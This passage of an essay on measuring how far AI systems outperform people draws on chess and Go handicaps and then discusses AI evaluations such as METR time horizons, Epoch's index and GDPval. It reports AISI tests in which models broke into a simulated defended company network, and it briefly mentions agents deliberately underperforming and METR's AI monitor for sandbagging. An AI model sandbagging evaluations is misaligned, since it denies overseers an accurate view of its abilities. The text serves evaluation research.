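Each comparison involves few games and different people, and Lenderman's match was unofficial, so the close agreement between the two differences is partly luck. But a gain of several hundred points is too large to dismiss.

The odds networks did not get these results by being stronger at normal chess. Stockfish beat the standard version of Leela 57.5–42.5 in the final of the 2025 Top Chess Engine Championship, according to Lichess (2025), and an odds network should do worse than standard Leela in even games, since it has learned to expect human mistakes. The first queen-odds network evaluated its starting position, a queen down, as equal, and its developer advised against using it for normal chess. So the engine that wins even games can be worse at giving odds, at least when the odds are large.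 None of these comparisons tests Stockfish against a grandmaster at knight odds, but Komodo was world computer champion when it lost to Smerdon.

The training also reduced how much strength Leela loses by starting without a piece. With ordinary networks and contempt, Leela performed at about 2800 on Lichess in rapid games at knight odds and 1800 at queen odds, a drop of 1,000 points. For the odds network, the developers' rule of thumb is 70 Elo points for each point of material, or 420 points for the six-point difference between a knight and a queen. This rough rule suggests that published Elo values for pieces partly measure how badly standard engines play without them.

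### An amateur with an extra queen

An experiment from an internet forum shows how misleading a standard engine can be. *When do brains beat brawn in chess* reports games between its author, a casual player with an estimated official rating of 1100, and Stockfish 14 at its highest Lichess setting. With an extra queen, the author won nine games out of ten. With two extra bishops, each side won two games. With an extra rook, the author lost about 20 games before drawing one, and needed roughly 30 more to win one.

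The author concluded that a player with a large enough advantage in resources can beat a much more intelligent opponent, and suggested that this might also be true of humans fighting a hostile AI. A later reviewer replied that Leela's queen-odds program had severely undermined the main result. According to Kaufman, a human needs to be close to international master strength, around 2400, to break even with that program in blitz. Stockfish's one win in ten against an 1100 player corresponds to a rating of only about 720. The amateur probably had more time than a blitz player, but the 600 points that Kaufman attributes to the time limit would explain only about a third of the difference.

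With a large enough handicap, a player could still beat any engine, as the author argued, but the experiment was a poor guide to how large the handicap must be. A 90% score against Stockfish would normally require a rating of about 3900, so the queen appeared to be worth 2,800 rating points to this player. By Kaufman's rule, it should have been worth less to this player than the 2,000 points it is worth to a grandmaster. The queen appeared to be worth more because Stockfish was using only part of its superiority.

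People in the discussion had suggested that this was because Stockfish had not trained on positions where it was a queen down, and because it was not trying to exploit weaker opponents. The trouble with missing bishops supports the first explanation. Joshi's experiment supports the second, since changing only the search made a large difference. The odds networks' training addresses both problems, so we can't tell from the match results how much each contributed.

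### A lower bound

A threshold handicap therefore depends on the program, its objective and its opponent. For example, in Jerusalem, Leela's search modeled its opponents as strong enough to score 50% at the odds, so it often allowed early draws by repetition, which weaker players accepted while stronger ones played on. Leela's performance rating was 2417 against titled players but only 2321 overall.

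Let $H(\pi, o)$ be the threshold handicap of program $\pi$ against opponent $o$. If $\pi_0$ is the program as it stands, and developers could turn it into any of a set of programs $\Pi$ by changing its training, objective or search, the largest handicap within their reach is

$$H_{\max}(o) = \max_{\pi \in \Pi} H(\pi, o) \ge H(\pi_0, o).$$

The odds results of a program that wasn't trained for odds play are a lower bound on how well its developers could make it play at odds. Komodo's loss to Smerdon in a rapid match at knight odds leaves open whether another engine could have beaten him at the same odds.

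The bound holds only for the true threshold, which a short match may overestimate. The bound also applies to a particular opponent at a particular time. Xiong improved with practice, and a player who finds a reliable opening against the program may later need a smaller handicap. Results for trained programs are lower bounds too. In December 2025 a larger network added about 50 Elo points to Leela's queen-odds program in tests against other programs, and nobody knows how far the program still is from the best possible play against humans.

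KataGo's results probably understate what is possible in Go for the same reason. In a reply on the forum that hosted the chess experiment, David Wu explained that the same network plays both sides in KataGo's handicap training, so if the stronger side finds a specific trick, the weaker side also learns it and starts avoiding it. This training encourages general strategies that work against a shallower search, but teaches KataGo nothing about the mistakes that humans share.

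Wu thinks KataGo plays too "honestly", and that top amateurs and professionals do better than it when they give more than six stones to much weaker players. He had no hard data for this. He puts KataGo's lead over the best professionals at about two stones under tournament conditions, close to the estimate from Shin's match. To build a program that could give humans larger handicaps, Wu would start by training a model of human play on the millions of games available online.

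## How can the margin be measured for AI systems outside board games?

Most tests of AI systems outside board games record only whether the system succeeded. For example, a coding agent may have to write a program that returns the right answers within ten seconds. A program that takes nine seconds and one that takes a tenth of a second both pass. If developers reward the agent only for passing, it has no reason to write the faster program, just as AlphaGo had no reason to win by more than half a point. Once the agent passes every time, an evaluator can learn little about its lead from the results, as with Master's 60–0 record.

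Votes between two answers also don't record the margin, which here is how much better one answer is than the other. On some websites, people read answers to the same question from two anonymous chatbots and pick the better one. The site then fits ratings to the votes. Like Elo ratings in Go, these ratings depend on the size of the advantage relative to the noise in the results. A chatbot could win 93% of the votes because its answers are slightly better and voters judge consistently, or because its answers are much better and voters judge erratically.

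### Two models that always broke in

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, ran into this problem in tests it reported in December 2026. It had built a simulated company network, called Zero Energy, to test whether AI models could break into a well-defended system without human help. AISI had planted a weakness for models to find in earlier networks of this kind, but it planted none in this one. The work took five months, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, and AISI's chief executive had expected the network to hold for much longer than it did. AISI tested three OpenAI models.

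| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all eleven, so by the formula for clean sweeps their success rates are probably above 78% and 76%, respectively. Success therefore doesn't separate the two models, but cost does. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs cost less than $168, so with a budget of about $168 it would succeed half of the time. The median cost is thus a threshold handicap in dollars. GPT-6 Astra's median cost is 2.6 times as high, and its median time is 2.8 times as long.

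Both ratios are rough. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, less than a third of the median, so a dozen runs can't fix the median precisely. If any of GPT-6 Astra's runs ended early because they were slow, its true median is higher. Neither model had to be quick to succeed, and an agent that only needs to get in eventually may spend far more than it would on a tight budget, so GPT-6.2 Astra may need less than $168.

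The network also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) adds that the models' cyber safeguards were off, so the results don't show what the public could do with them. AISI could make the next test harder by removing the extra access and adding defenders until a model fails half the time. The model would then face an opponent, as Go players do. But defenders aren't a uniform unit like handicap stones, since one skilled defender may be more effective than five poor ones.

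An earlier AISI network, The Last Ones, had a more useful level of difficulty for a while. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in six attempts out of ten, while an older version and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each succeeded in three. Runs near a 50% success rate are the most informative, but ten are still very few, since two equally good models would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

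When models pass every time, evaluators usually build a harder test. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitBench but 39% on a version rebuilt using vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post. The security company Irregular uses 226 challenges of varying difficulty, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. On Zero Energy, Astra scored 100% and Sol scored zero, which shows that Astra is stronger but puts no upper limit on the gap.

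An agent that stops once it has done well enough does more when evaluators demand more, but an agent that underperforms on purpose may not. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, therefore had an AI review GPT-5's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, as its *Progress Report* (2025) describes.

### More time for people, less computation for the system

Time is the most natural handicap when an expert competes with an AI system. METR compared human experts and AI agents under different time limits in RE-Bench, its 2024 set of seven machine-learning research problems. Each attempt received a numerical score, so better solutions earned more than those that merely worked. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, they scored twice as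 high as the agents.

Both sides had the same amount of time in these comparisons. To measure a handicap, METR would have had to fix the agents' time and extend the experts' until the scores were equal. The 2024 agents are also far weaker than current ones, so the comparisons are now useful mainly for their design.

METR's researchers used time differently in a pilot experiment in November 2026. They randomly assigned participants either the older Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, both Anthropic models, and gave everyone eight hours of active work to make the same program run faster. According to METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which the researchers express as a speed-up of 1.8 times. The Opus 4.6 group would therefore have needed a head start of about 3.6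 hours to match the Fable 5 group.

This is close to a threshold handicap, but for teams of a person and a model. The human share of the work can hide part of the difference between the models. If two of the eight hours were spent on thinking that neither model could speed up, Fable 5 cut the remaining work from 6 hours to 2.4, a speed-up of 2.5 times. The pilot also used only one task.

The evaluator has no starting advantage of known size to give the experts. A second handicap stone is worth about 14 points in any game of Go, but the value of an extra hour varies. The first hour of work on a slow program may halve its running time, and the eighth may save one per cent. On some problems the experts would fail however long they had, so no amount of extra time would make the contest even.

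An evaluator can also restrict the system. In the test described in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, the model had to answer without first writing out its reasoning (its chain of thought, or CoT). This resembles making KataGo play without search. Under this restriction, GPT-6 Astra succeeded an estimated 50% of the time on tasks that take a person somewhere between 8 minutes and an hour, most likely 15 to 40 minutes. In earlier work with the same tasks, the researchers had predicted that models would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

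The estimate is wide because GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of the tasks even with the handicap. The estimate may also understate what the developers could achieve. If they trained the model to write out its reasoning, its results without written reasoning are a lower bound, like Komodo's results at knight odds.

### How hard a task the system can do

Instead of weakening the stronger side, an evaluator can make the task harder until the system fails half of the time. METR does this with its time horizons, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced. The difficulty of a task is the time $t$ that a human expert needs for it. METR fits a curve to each system's results, which can be written as

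$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}.$$

Here $b$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the system should succeed half the time. With a two-hour horizon and $b = 1$, the system succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The formula has the same shape as Elo's, with a task in place of the opponent and the logarithm of the task's length in place of the opponent's rating.

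The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt them, and defines each task's length as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. It runs each AI agent six times on each task. The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works, since agents are usually several times faster than people when they succeed.

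Chance plays a smaller part in these results than in a handicap game. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate at that length therefore depends largely on which tasks METR chose.

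In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take an expert eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. This was still not enough to measure the strongest models reliably. In its February progress report, METR (2026) already considered the larger collection nearly saturated. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and since May METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

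Testing on only the hardest tasks did not solve the problem. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of them and could not find an upper limit on its abilities. The model made some mistakes, such as misreading detailed instructions and choosing poor measures of success in an open-ended research task. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it also based that judgement on past trends and information from Anthropic. Five months later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

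Go organisers can add a sixth handicap stone if five are too few. Adding a 100-hour task means designing it and then paying several experts to work on it for more than two weeks each, even though some of them will fail to complete it. Harder tasks therefore run out just when a system becomes strong enough that measuring it requires them.

An hour is also a less regular unit than a point in Go. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the systems. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

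The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimates that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two experts would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting experts' failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so METR's tasks are better for measuring how fast systems improve than how far one system is ahead of a person.

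Different tasks can give very different time horizons. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's measurements with figures from research work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon for the leading models in September 2026 was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. When Naam compared the same models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

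Some difference is to be expected, because METR uses well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and it has found that agents do worse on messier ones. Impossible tasks could also distort the comparison, an objection that Naam addresses. If more than a fifth of the longer internal tasks had no solution, no model could reach 80% on them. The figures are good evidence against treating a horizon as the length of any job a model can do, but they don't show that METR's measurements are wrong for its own tasks.

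### One rating from many tests

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tries to get around the limits of any one test by combining many of them in the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams, to estimate the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark at the same time. If model $m$ has ability $C_m$, and benchmark $b$ has difficulty $D_b$ and slope $\alpha_b$, the expected score is

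$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

This is also a form of Elo's formula. It lets Epoch compare models that took different tests, provided that results from other models link those tests. When models saturate one benchmark, a harder one can replace it.

Treating each test as an opponent lets us convert solve rates to an Elo difference. In Irregular's results, one model solved 86 of 226 challenges, which gives odds of 0.61, and another solved 34, which gives odds of 0.18. The Elo difference is $400\log_{10}(0.61/0.18)$, or about 216 points using the unrounded odds. This treats all the challenges as equally hard. If some were too easy or too hard for both models, their identical results would hide part of the gap, and the real difference would be larger. An item response model can correct for this by estimating the difficulties separately.

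Some of Epoch AI's scores on the index leave more uncertainty about how strong a model might be than about how weak it might be.

| Model | Index score | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 147.3 | 156.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.6 | 152.3 | 163.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.3 | 153.5 | 163.9 |

Each upper limit is more than twice as far from the score as the lower limit, probably because a strong model fails few tasks, which leaves little evidence that it is no stronger. For the same reason, when an agent wins every game of a Go match, the results set no upper limit on its rating lead.

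The scale is also hard to interpret. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps, so we can say that one model is better than another but not how much better. In Epoch's formula, a one-point gain always changes the odds on a given benchmark by the same factor, but it doesn't necessarily make the same difference to what people can do with the model.

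A single number also does not describe a model that is strong in one field and weak in another. According to noze, GPT-6 Astra did best in cybersecurity but came third on an index of coding agents and last among the models compared on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions.

Unlike a Go opponent, a benchmark also doesn't adapt to the model's weaknesses. A model can therefore top the index despite a flaw like KataGo's weakness to the ring-capturing attack.

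### Professionals as judges

Experts can judge work that a computer can't grade. In GDPval, which OpenAI published in 2025, professionals from 44 occupations contributed tasks from their own work. Other professionals in the same field then compared a model's finished documents with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. This is fairer than the commentary on Lee Sedol's match, because the commentators knew who was playing and were judging an unfinished game.

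A blind comparison records only which piece of work won. If a model's reports win 95% of the time, the judges may think them slightly better or vastly better. The testing company Artificial Analysis has its own version, GDPval-AA, in which an AI model compares other models' work and the results are converted into Elo-type ratings. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 ranked first with a rating of 1932 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). This rating reflects how often the judge prefers Fable 5's work to other models', but not how much better the work is.

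Evaluators could recover part of the margin by asking judges how many hours it would take to bring the worse piece of work up to the standard of the better one. A report that needs ten minutes of correction and one that needs two days might lose equally often to a better report. The answers would still depend on the judges' skill, and no stronger judges would be available once systems surpass the best professionals. Judges who don't see why an unusual solution is good may mark it down, as Redmond at first mistook AlphaGo's move 37 for an error.

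AI systems may still be some way from doing ordinary office work so well that people who know the work can't fault it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models with the highest scores on Epoch's own index. One organisation's tasks are a narrow sample, but the result shows that a model can be well ahead of every other model and still produce work that knowledgeable people find fault with.

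### Correct proofs and working programs

If a system writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a simple program can check every step, even when no human could have found the argument. The judge therefore doesn't need to be stronger than the system. A correct proof of something mathematicians had tried and failed to prove for decades is excellent evidence that the system can do something they had not managed.

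A proof that passes a checker is strong evidence that a system solved the problem, but much weaker evidence of how far ahead the system is. Suppose one system proves a theorem at its first attempt and another succeeds once in a thousand attempts. If the second makes 3,000 attempts and keeps only a proof that passes the checker, it has a 95% chance of finding one. The two proofs may be identical, but the second system needed far more computation. To compare the systems, an evaluator needs to know how many attempts each made, how much computation they used and how much help people gave.

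The proof's length and style are poor guides to the system's strength too. A checker accepts both a clumsy proof of a million lines and an elegant one of a thousand. A system that only has to satisfy the checker may leave in steps it could easily have removed, the equivalent of slack moves. The evaluator could ask for a shorter proof or set a harder theorem, but nobody knows in advance how much harder one open problem is than another.

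Working programs allow finer measurements because they can be partly right. Epoch gave AI models weeks to rebuild real programs from scratch, some tens of thousands of lines long. The best model scored 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), so the test could still distinguish stronger models in July 2026. The original program provides the right answers, much as an exact solver did in the Go endgames, so the evaluator doesn't have to be a better programmer than the model.

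If a future model scores 100%, evaluators could then measure how fast its programs run or how much memory they use. They would have to tell the model beforehand that this counts, and preferably reward it for this in training. If a model only had to pass the tests, a slow program doesn't show that it couldn't write a faster one, just as AlphaGo's half-point win over Ke Jie doesn't show that it couldn't have won by more.
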